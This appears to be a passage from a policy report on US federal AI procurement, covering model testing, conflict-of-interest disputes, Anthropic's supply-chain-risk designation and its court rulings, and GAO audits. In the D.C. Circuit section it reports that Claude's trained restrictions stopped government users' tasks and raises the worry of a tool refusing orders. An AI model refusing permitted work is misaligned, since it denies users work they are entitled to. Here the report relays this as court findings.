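Suppose the current model gets 4 percent of cases wrong and its replacement gets 6 percent wrong. In a test of 500 cases, the agency would expect 20 errors from the old model and 30 from the new one, a gap that could easily be luck. With 2,000 cases, it would expect 80 and 120, a gap almost three times as large as chance typically produces. If an expert needs five minutes to grade each of the new model's 2,000 answers, the grading takes 167 hours and costs about $11,700 at $70 an hour. Ten people could finish in just over two days, well within the strategy's 30 days.

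Speed is a poor excuse for not testing ordinary uses, but rare, serious errors are harder to test for. If the model makes no dangerous mistake in 2,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 670. At that rate, a tool that answers 10,000 questions a day would make about 15 such mistakes. For a use like targeting, the department would need many more test cases, including some in which an enemy tries to deceive the system. It would also need people who can stop a bad recommendation.

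Test cases also don't show how staff behave, which requires operational testing. Staff may stop checking a model that is usually right, or not know what to do when the network fails. This behavior probably changes more slowly than the models do, so a full operational test every year or two could stay useful through several updates, with the quick comparison repeated for each new version.

The agency would also need the old version to stay available until it had finished testing the new one. The FDA had this kind of overlap when it ran Claude and Gemini side by side in Elsa. The vendor of a commercial service normally decides when to retire a model, so the agency has to negotiate for the overlap before it signs the contract.

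## Favoritism, conflicts of interest and retaliation in AI awards

An agency that skips a formal comparison of products saves time but leaves little evidence of why it chose one seller over another, which makes suspicions of favoritism hard to prove or dispel. In the two biggest disputes over AI awards so far, critics have accused officials of favoring Elon Musk's company xAI, and a federal judge has found that officials unlawfully punished Anthropic.

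### What the law forbids and what a complainant must prove

| Rule | What it forbids | What a complainant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conflicts (18 U.S.C. 208) | Officials working on a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer | The official knew of the interest and took part "personally and substantially" |
| Special government employees (18 U.S.C. 202) | This status is for people an agency expects to need for at most 130 days a year; the bar on financial conflicts still applies to them | The same as above |
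| Organizational conflicts (FAR) | A company gaining unfair inside information, writing the rules for its own competition or judging its own work | "Hard facts", in GAO's phrase, rather than suspicion |
| Procurement Integrity Act (41 U.S.C. 2101–2107) | Leaking or obtaining rivals' bids or the agency's scoring before an award; hiding job talks with a bidder | That protected information changed hands, or that the talks took place |

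Violating Section 208 is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is willful. But the law doesn't cover friendship, political loyalty or gratitude for a campaign donation, and it exempts the president and vice president. An agency can also waive it in writing for an official whose financial interest is too small to affect their judgment. Under a separate ethics regulation, officials must stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless their agency approves. Breaking that rule can lead to discipline but isn't a crime.

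A complainant who alleges plain bias has an even harder task, because GAO and the courts presume that officials act in good faith.

In an ordinary competition, the agency's file shows who bid, how evaluators scored each offer and why the winner won. If a loser protests, its lawyers can normally see the relevant parts. With a prototype OT, a rival usually can't get GAO to review the selection, so it doesn't see the evaluation. With a modification to a reseller's contract, there may be no evaluation, because nobody compared the product with another.

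The ethics laws still apply on both routes. Section 208 covers any "particular matter", and Congress extended the Procurement Integrity Act to prototype OTs. It is less clear that the act covers a modification, because it defines a procurement as a purchase made through competitive procedures. In practice, the evidence has to come from leaks, public records requests, Congress or an inspector general.

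### xAI's defense award and Grok's place on the Schedule

Musk worked in the White House as a special government employee from January to May 30, 2025, and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project. He owned a large part of xAI throughout. The Defense Department announced xAI's prototype award on July 14, about six weeks after he left and about a week after Grok posted antisemitic messages praising Hitler. GSA announced the 42-cent Grok offer in September.

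In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE staff were using Grok to analyze government data and had encouraged the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. If Musk personally took part in a decision to use Grok, he could have violated section 208, but Reuters didn't establish that he took part.

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the department had chosen xAI for the prototype award, whether Musk had gained an improper advantage from his access to government information, and what the department would do about Grok's unreliable and offensive answers. A former Pentagon AI specialist had told NBC News that xAI wasn't part of the department's discussions before he left in March. If so, xAI was a late addition. That is suspicious, but it also has an innocent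 explanation, since xAI was a young company whose models had only recently caught up with its rivals'.

The department doesn't appear to have published a full answer to Warren. The White House had said in February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself from any contract in which he had a conflict, but there is no public record of the matters from which he withdrew. His financial disclosure was confidential, as is usual for unpaid special government employees.

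There is a reasonable case that xAI got no special treatment in the defense award. It had a competitive model, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards with the same ceiling and the same initial payment of about $2 million. But equal terms don't show that the selection was fair. To settle that, the department would have to release the date of xAI's proposal, the evaluators' comments and any contacts with Musk's staff.

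The evidence of political involvement is stronger for Grok's place on the GSA Schedule. In August 2025 WIRED reported that GSA had dropped plans to offer Grok after the chatbot's antisemitic posts, and that a senior GSA official then emailed staff telling them to put xAI back on the Schedule as soon as possible, citing the White House. Musk had left government by then, so the email isn't evidence that he broke section 208. An instruction from the White House to list a product isn't necessarily illegal either, particularly when GSA was offering similar terms to other American companies. But it suggests that the timing depended on something other than GSA's own review of the product.

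No inspector general or court appears to have published a finding that anyone broke the law in either xAI deal, or that nobody did.

### Officials' investments and past employers

Senior officials must file public reports that list their assets and give the values in broad ranges. A report can show that an official owned shares in an AI company, but it doesn't show whether the official worked on that company's contract.

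The best-known example is David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm. The White House gave him written waivers because it considered his remaining interests too small a part of his wealth to affect his judgment. In November 2025 the New York Times counted more than 400 AI-related investments among his holdings. Sacks denied using the job to enrich himself. With a valid waiver, he could lawfully work on policy that affected those investments. There is no public evidence that he chose any vendor for OneGov or for the defense prototypes.

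Past employment is common too. Greg Barbaccia, who publicly discussed the OneGov renewals as federal chief information officer, had spent about a decade at Palantir. He had left years before, well outside the one-year period in the ethics regulation. Publishing recusals and waivers promptly would let outsiders compare them with the awards. That is a better safeguard than barring everyone who has ever worked for a technology company, which would exclude most people who know how to buy software.

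### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI executive who was then advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Their part-time unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology, and its members could keep their company jobs.

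Section 208 generally applies to reserve officers while they are on duty, and it treats an employer's financial interests as the officer's own. Weil could therefore advise the Army on how to recruit engineers, but he couldn't lawfully help it decide whether to buy ChatGPT. The Army said the four would not share information with their companies or work on projects that could benefit those companies financially.

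Critics noticed that the Defense Department announced OpenAI's prototype award three days after the ceremony, and that on August 1 the Army announced an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The OpenAI timing is weak evidence of favoritism, because a different office made the award and must have negotiated it before Weil joined the military. Palantir had also been selling to the Army for years.

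Inside information is a more realistic worry. An executive who hears which problems trouble Army commanders can guess what the Army will buy next, even if nobody mentions a contract. The FAR's rules on organizational conflicts cover this advantage, but a contracting officer can act only after learning what the executive heard. No inspector general or court has publicly found that any of the four misused the position.

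### The order against Anthropic and the two designations

With disfavor, as with favoritism, the question is whether officials judged the product and its terms or the people selling it. There is much more evidence in Anthropic's case because the company sued and the government had to hand over its records.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began in fall 2025, when the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

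On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day and moved to drop it from the Schedule. GSA restored Claude after Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on March 26.

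Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two different laws, which is why there were two lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
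| What it covers | The Defense Department's national security systems | An agency's information technology more broadly |
| Who reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld, 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

Both laws require the agency to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

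### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering. He wrote it on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't contest, that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it. Any change requires a new version, which the department tests before it replaces the old one. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's remaining reason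 was its lack of trust in Anthropic, which Michael had based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin thought the government had failed to prove this, partly because Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government would be unlikely to negotiate for software that it believed Anthropic would sabotage.

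The government has more latitude when it acts as a customer, for instance by ending a contract. Judge Lin held that the government went well beyond the role of a customer when it barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to boycott the company. Section 3252 does not authorize such a boycott.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She found that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, Treasury and State, had issued unlawful orders to stop using Claude, but that the evidence didn't show a final decision at five others, including Health and Human Services and NASA.

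In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. His group, the America First Policy Institute, favors the administration, but the concern is serious. A commander can't plan around a tool that might refuse an order. That is a good reason to choose another model, but a poor reason to bar a defense contractor's payroll office from using Claude.

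### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, drew very different conclusions from much the same events.

Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin had found that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and the company's chief executive then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

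The majority's reading of the statute matters most for other sellers. Anthropic argued that a "supply chain risk" must involve ill intent. The majority disagreed and judged Anthropic by what it did, whatever its reasons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" to include openly controlling how a product works and "deny" to include declining to allow something.

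Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about deceptive, deliberately subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable would qualify as a risk.

CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the department can now use the law to force sellers to accept its terms. The written findings provide some protection, because an agency can't exclude a company just for charging too much or limiting the number of users. But they won't protect sellers much if judges defer to the department on both necessity and alternatives, as this panel largely did.

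The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It found the procedure fair because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and why, then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the department's formal determination only on March 19, sixteen days after the date on the document.

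### How the two rulings fit together

The rulings are compatible under the wording of the statutes. A company can be "any person" without being "an adversary", and it can openly "manipulate" a product without trying to "subvert" it. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government took this view before the D.C. Circuit ruled, arguing that the two designations were "distinct agency actions".

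The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism drove the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term. The courts judged different government actions, but Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. The D.C. Circuit is a higher court than Lin's, but it couldn't overturn her ruling because it doesn't hear appeals from California.

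As of early December 2026, the practical position seems to be:

- The Defense Department may keep Claude out of its contracts, and out of subcontracts for its work.
- It may not forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Even the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 covers only work for the agency.
- Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and may not carry out the president's February order.

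Civilian agencies had started buying again well before the final rulings. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through Carahsoft in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Officials also contradicted each other. On September 2 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Anthropic and the government as "in tune together", and a day later Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk. Meanwhile the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work.

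This could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides put that appeal on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

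### What a buyer may do when it dislikes a seller's terms

An agency can buy a different product. Lin wrote that the Defense Department was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling doesn't stop agencies from lawfully ending their contracts with Anthropic. An agency can make "any lawful use" a requirement when it asks for offers, and reject a seller that won't accept it. If it has already bought the product, it can let the order run out. It can also end the contract early for the government's convenience under the standard commercial clause and pay what it owes for the work so far, which is almost nothing on a one-dollar order.

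An agency that refuses to buy a product may still end up using it, though. Claude reached the Defense Department partly through other companies' software, such as Palantir's, so the department could have refused to sign anything with Anthropic and still depended on its model. This is the best argument for an exclusion power that reaches subcontractors. But the department could address much of the problem in its contract with Palantir by requiring that every model in the system be available for any lawful use. A court that took the "less intrusive measures" test seriously would ask why that requirement wasn't enough.

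Debarment bars a company from new contracts across the federal government. It is for fraud, serious failures to perform and similar misconduct, which doesn't include refusing to sell on the buyer's terms. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before a final decision.

An agency may not end a contract to punish a company for speaking on a public issue, unless the agency's needs as a customer outweigh the company's right to speak. This rule can be hard to apply because a company's contract terms and public statements often concern the same issue, as Anthropic's did. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. If so, outsiders will hear less about the terms on which the government buys AI.

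If an agency wants a model to analyze intercepted messages and the seller's terms forbid it, a contracting officer can safely record that the product can't do the job and then order a competitor's, even if the seller complains publicly. But if an official announces on social media that the agency is cutting off the company, attacks the company's politics, and asks for a risk assessment the next working day, the company has most of the evidence it needs to sue.

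## What auditors have found about federal AI purchases

GAO and agency inspectors general both audit federal purchasing. GAO works for Congress and can compare many agencies at once. Each large agency's inspector general is an internal watchdog who reports to both the agency's head and Congress. Nearly all the purchases these auditors examined in depth were older than the OneGov deals or of a different kind, so their findings help in judging those deals mostly by analogy.

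### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

The most relevant audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO asked how agencies were buying AI, what problems they faced and whether they were ready to share what they had learned. It studied 13 purchases at GSA and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, reading 44 contracts and agreements and interviewing the officials involved. The purchases ranged from face matching at airports to software that detects seizures, and only four used generative AI.

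One of those four is a fairly close parallel to the OneGov deals. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ordered a generative AI tool through the Schedule to help communities plan for natural disasters. Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long to meet their deadlines, but that limited the AI terms they could include, so they couldn't require the company to test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026. This is only one case, but it shows that an agency can give up useful protections by ordering from a catalogue, even when it pays an ordinary price.

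GSA acquired another chatbot while buying software to track building maintenance. It hadn't asked for one, but the vendor offered it as an extra. GAO warned that agencies that get AI this way, without contract terms written for the AI, run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of the model becoming less reliable over time.

GAO grouped officials' complaints into six areas:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
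| Too few experts | Veterans Affairs struggled to set criteria for choosing a company to help process benefit claims |
| Data and intellectual property rights | FEMA couldn't share a model's estimates of storm and flood damage with state partners, because it hadn't obtained the rights |
| Slow contracting | Veterans Affairs leaders said an ordinary contract can take two years to award |
| Vague requirements | Early contracts for Maven, the military's image analysis program, gave officials no way to hold companies to weekly deliverables |
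| Testing | Commerce Department officials said no well-defined, universal tests exist |
| Price | A company proposed charging the Army about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year for AI licenses |

The Army rejected that last proposal, which would have cost over $500 million a year.

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including Commerce, reported all six problems. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO picked problems that most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with the rest. But the examples are specific, and officials had little reason to invent problems that made their own programs look bad.

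GAO also described two programs that had learned from experience. Maven's managers gave several companies small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones. For USAi, GSA was running leading models through the same tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justified their "often much higher prices". GSA had also written contract language for USAi that settled who owned the data and limited sellers' access to chats, so it had experience with such terms well before its standard AI clause took effect in October 2026.

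GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned. Veterans Affairs, for example, dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because the improvement didn't justify the extra cost. Nobody wrote down the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA officials noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of homes apart. They told the company but kept no record for colleagues using the same contract elsewhere.

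GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including good contract clauses, and send them to a shared library that GSA runs. All four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026, but GAO still listed all four recommendations as open that month. GAO closes a recommendation only after confirming what an agency has done, so the agencies may have already finished some of the work.

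The recommendation is sensible but modest compared with the problems GAO found. A busy contracting officer may never open the library, and written lessons don't give an agency the data scientist it lacked. Shared contract clauses would probably help most because officers can copy them directly into an order, and officials told GAO they wanted such clauses.

### Counting uses without counting purchases

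GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a July report on generative AI, found that the number of reported generative AI uses at 11 agencies with AI inventories rose almost ninefold in a year, from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Total reported AI uses roughly doubled, from 571 to 1,110, so generative AI's share rose from 6 percent to 25 percent.

The increase in reported uses is good evidence that interest was growing quickly before anyone offered a chatbot for a dollar, but it is a poor measure of purchases. The inventories count a pilot for five people and a chatbot for a whole department as one use each. They also include tools that agencies built themselves, and some of the increase may come from more careful reporting.

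GAO has repeatedly found incomplete AI inventories. In 2022 it recommended that the Defense Department plan how to build its AI inventory, and the department agreed. GAO later testified to a congressional subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs had still not carried out a recommendation to update its own inventory.

Unlike most agencies, the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, so GAO had to choose the defense purchases for its April 2026 audit from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Officials later told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

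Poor inventories also make auditing harder. GAO chose most of its civilian cases from agencies' public lists and news reports, so it was less likely to find a purchase that an agency had forgotten to list. An auditor trying to find out which offices depended on Claude before its one-dollar offer ended would have the same difficulty.

### The Defense Department's missing guidance

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined whether the Defense Department had told its staff how to buy AI. Auditors asked 13 private companies what they consider when they acquire AI, then compared the answers with the department's documents. Some companies stressed settling intellectual property and data rights while negotiating a contract. A few defense offices had informal material on this, but the department had no department-wide guidance and no timetable for writing any.

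GAO recommended that the Defense Department's AI office, the CDAO, issue department-wide guidance, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own versions. The department agreed with all four recommendations and planned to publish a formal instruction by September 2024. The three services were waiting for the department's guidance before writing their own, so a delay in the first could also delay the rest.

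GAO's website still listed all four as open in April 2026. Its progress notes date from 2023 and 2024, so the department may have acted since, but GAO's 2026 audit found a similar delay. The department's 2022 strategy called for a toolkit with standard contract clauses and criteria for judging AI systems. The toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025, by which time the department had signed its prototype agreements with all four frontier AI companies.

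A newer report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of October 14, 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the department's program for making its AI safe and trustworthy. The report is mainly about managing AI, but it also matters for purchases because the department must put its safety requirements into contracts if it wants companies to follow them.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI use each. Four said that none of their requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the model's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but it is worrying that three respondents couldn't answer a basic question about monitoring.

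The office responsible for the program was also short of staff, with only three of its ten authorized positions filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In August 2025, the department moved the CDAO down a level, so its head now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary.

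GAO recommended that the CDAO fix its staffing and set clear roles and a meeting schedule for the forum where officials resolve Responsible AI problems. It also suggested that Congress consider directing the Defense Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI issues. GAO seems to have been losing patience, since auditors don't usually need Congress to enforce recommendations that an agency has accepted.

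### Whether anyone checks Schedule prices

Agencies rely on GSA's judgment that Schedule prices are fair, but GSA's inspector general has doubted since at least 2022 that GSA checks those prices well enough.

GSA's Office of Inspector General concluded in an earlier audit, *Federal Agencies and Taxpayers at Risk of Overpaying for Goods and Services*, that GSA could not assure agencies that Schedule prices would lead to the lowest overall cost. It blamed flawed pricing tools, among other things. In 2024 the office studied 19 contracts that GSA had each made by merging a company's separate Schedule contracts. GSA had not always used the government's buying power when it analyzed the prices, according to Executive Gov's *OIG Report Calls on FAS to Scrutinize Pricing When Consolidating MAS Contracts*.

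The inspector general returned to the subject in February 2026, examining whether GSA was dealing with large price differences across the Schedule. The audit, *Federal Agencies Are at Risk of Overpaying for Products* (2026), concluded that agencies could pay too much.

GSA's main remedy is to collect more data. Since 2016 it has asked some Schedule contractors to report what agencies actually paid them, and in June 2025 it extended this reporting to all Schedule contractors, starting in fiscal 2026. The inspector general objected that GSA had "never effectively implemented" the program, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled with ‘shortcomings’*.

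An August 2026 audit found that the data is hard to use partly because companies entered manufacturers' names and part numbers inconsistently, which kept GSA's systems from reliably matching identical products. Two of the systems also had low rates of complete pricing data (Jamison (2026), in *GSA Watchdog Flags FAS Product Data Gaps Affecting Price Systems*).

None of these was an audit of AI prices. OneGov may reduce the problem of different prices for the same product, since every agency gets the same discount. But GSA still needs a benchmark to know whether half of OpenAI's list price is a good deal. Large companies negotiate their own discounts in private, and tokens from different models aren't equivalent. If GSA struggles to match two listings of the same printer, it will probably find it harder to compare models that change several times a year.

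The inspector general had also warned GSA that its workload was growing at a bad time. GSA was preparing to take over the purchasing of common goods and services from the rest of the government. The *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists both awarding and administering contracts and GSA's own reorganization among the agency's most serious challenges.

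### What the audits leave out

The 44 contracts and agreements in GAO's April 2026 audit date from September 2018 to February 2025. OpenAI made its one-dollar offer six months after the last of them. GAO also looked at OneGov, but in less depth, and relied on GSA's account of the program's benefits, such as transparent pricing. It mentioned the four defense prototype agreements without examining them in detail. GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best.

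These audits leave the main questions about OneGov unanswered. The auditors did not test GSA's savings figures, count how many agencies kept a product after the discount ended, check whether agencies had compared products before ordering, or examine a metered bill.

Auditors won't fill these gaps quickly. GAO's review took 18 months. If GAO began an equally long audit of the metered deals in December 2026, it would publish in June 2028, six months before OpenAI's discount ends and just in time to help GSA negotiate the next agreement. A narrower audit of GSA's savings estimate would be useful before then, and could be done sooner because GSA should already have the calculations.

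### Limits on the auditors

GAO may not have the right to inspect the companies' records under all four AI prototype agreements.

The Defense Department has also been slow to review GAO's draft reports. GAO (2025) found that over a six-month period the department took 42 days on average to comment, against a deadline of 30, and in one case took 182 days. Security reviews, which GAO needs before it can publish some reports, averaged 74 days. GAO eventually issued three reports without the department's comments.

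The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined how the department handles GAO's requests for information and recommended that officials agree with GAO on procedures for highly sensitive material. The department's director of administration and management accepted the recommendations addressed to that office. Such procedures would matter a great deal for any audit of AI models on classified networks.

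An executive order that President Trump signed on November 20, 2026, could make it harder to get information from the companies themselves. Contractors must now tell the administration about congressional inquiries into their federal work and withhold anything the administration considers privileged, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*. Those that don't comply could lose their contracts and be suspended from future work. The White House presents the order as a defense of executive privilege against overreach by Congress.

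It is unclear whether the order covers requests from GAO, which is part of the legislative branch. If it does, GAO would find it harder to produce reports like its 2023 one, which relied on information from private companies. Even if it doesn't, a senator who asks Carahsoft how many agencies renewed Claude may have to wait longer for an answer.

GAO's independence is also in question. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director, to lead it as comptroller general for a 15-year term. A bipartisan commission had not yet been able to recommend candidates, according to a Government Executive report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Sidelines Congress in GAO Pick* (2026). Members of both parties criticized the process. According to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Dems Slam GOP & GAO Nom* (2026), Democrats attacked both Ueland and the Republicans advancing his nomination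 at his confirmation hearing later that month.

Lockwood-Shabat (2026), in *Ueland’s GAO nomination puts Congress’s power of the purse to the test*, points out that Ueland has served in an administration that disagrees with GAO about when the executive branch may withhold money Congress has appropriated. The conflict would extend to AI buying, because GAO used OMB's buying rules as the standard for its April audit. If Ueland led GAO, it would be judging policies from OMB, the office he had just left.

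He wouldn't necessarily suppress an audit. GAO's staff follow published auditing standards, and much of their work begins with a request from Congress, which limits the comptroller general's control over what they audit. Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, requested the April audit. But the comptroller general still has a lot of influence over how hard GAO presses an agency that won't hand over records.

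Tillis is now one of the main obstacles to Ueland's confirmation. A Senate committee advanced the nomination by December 1, but Tillis blocked Ueland from joining the group of nominees that the Senate plans to confirm in a single vote (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). As of December 5, Senate leaders had left Ueland out of that group.
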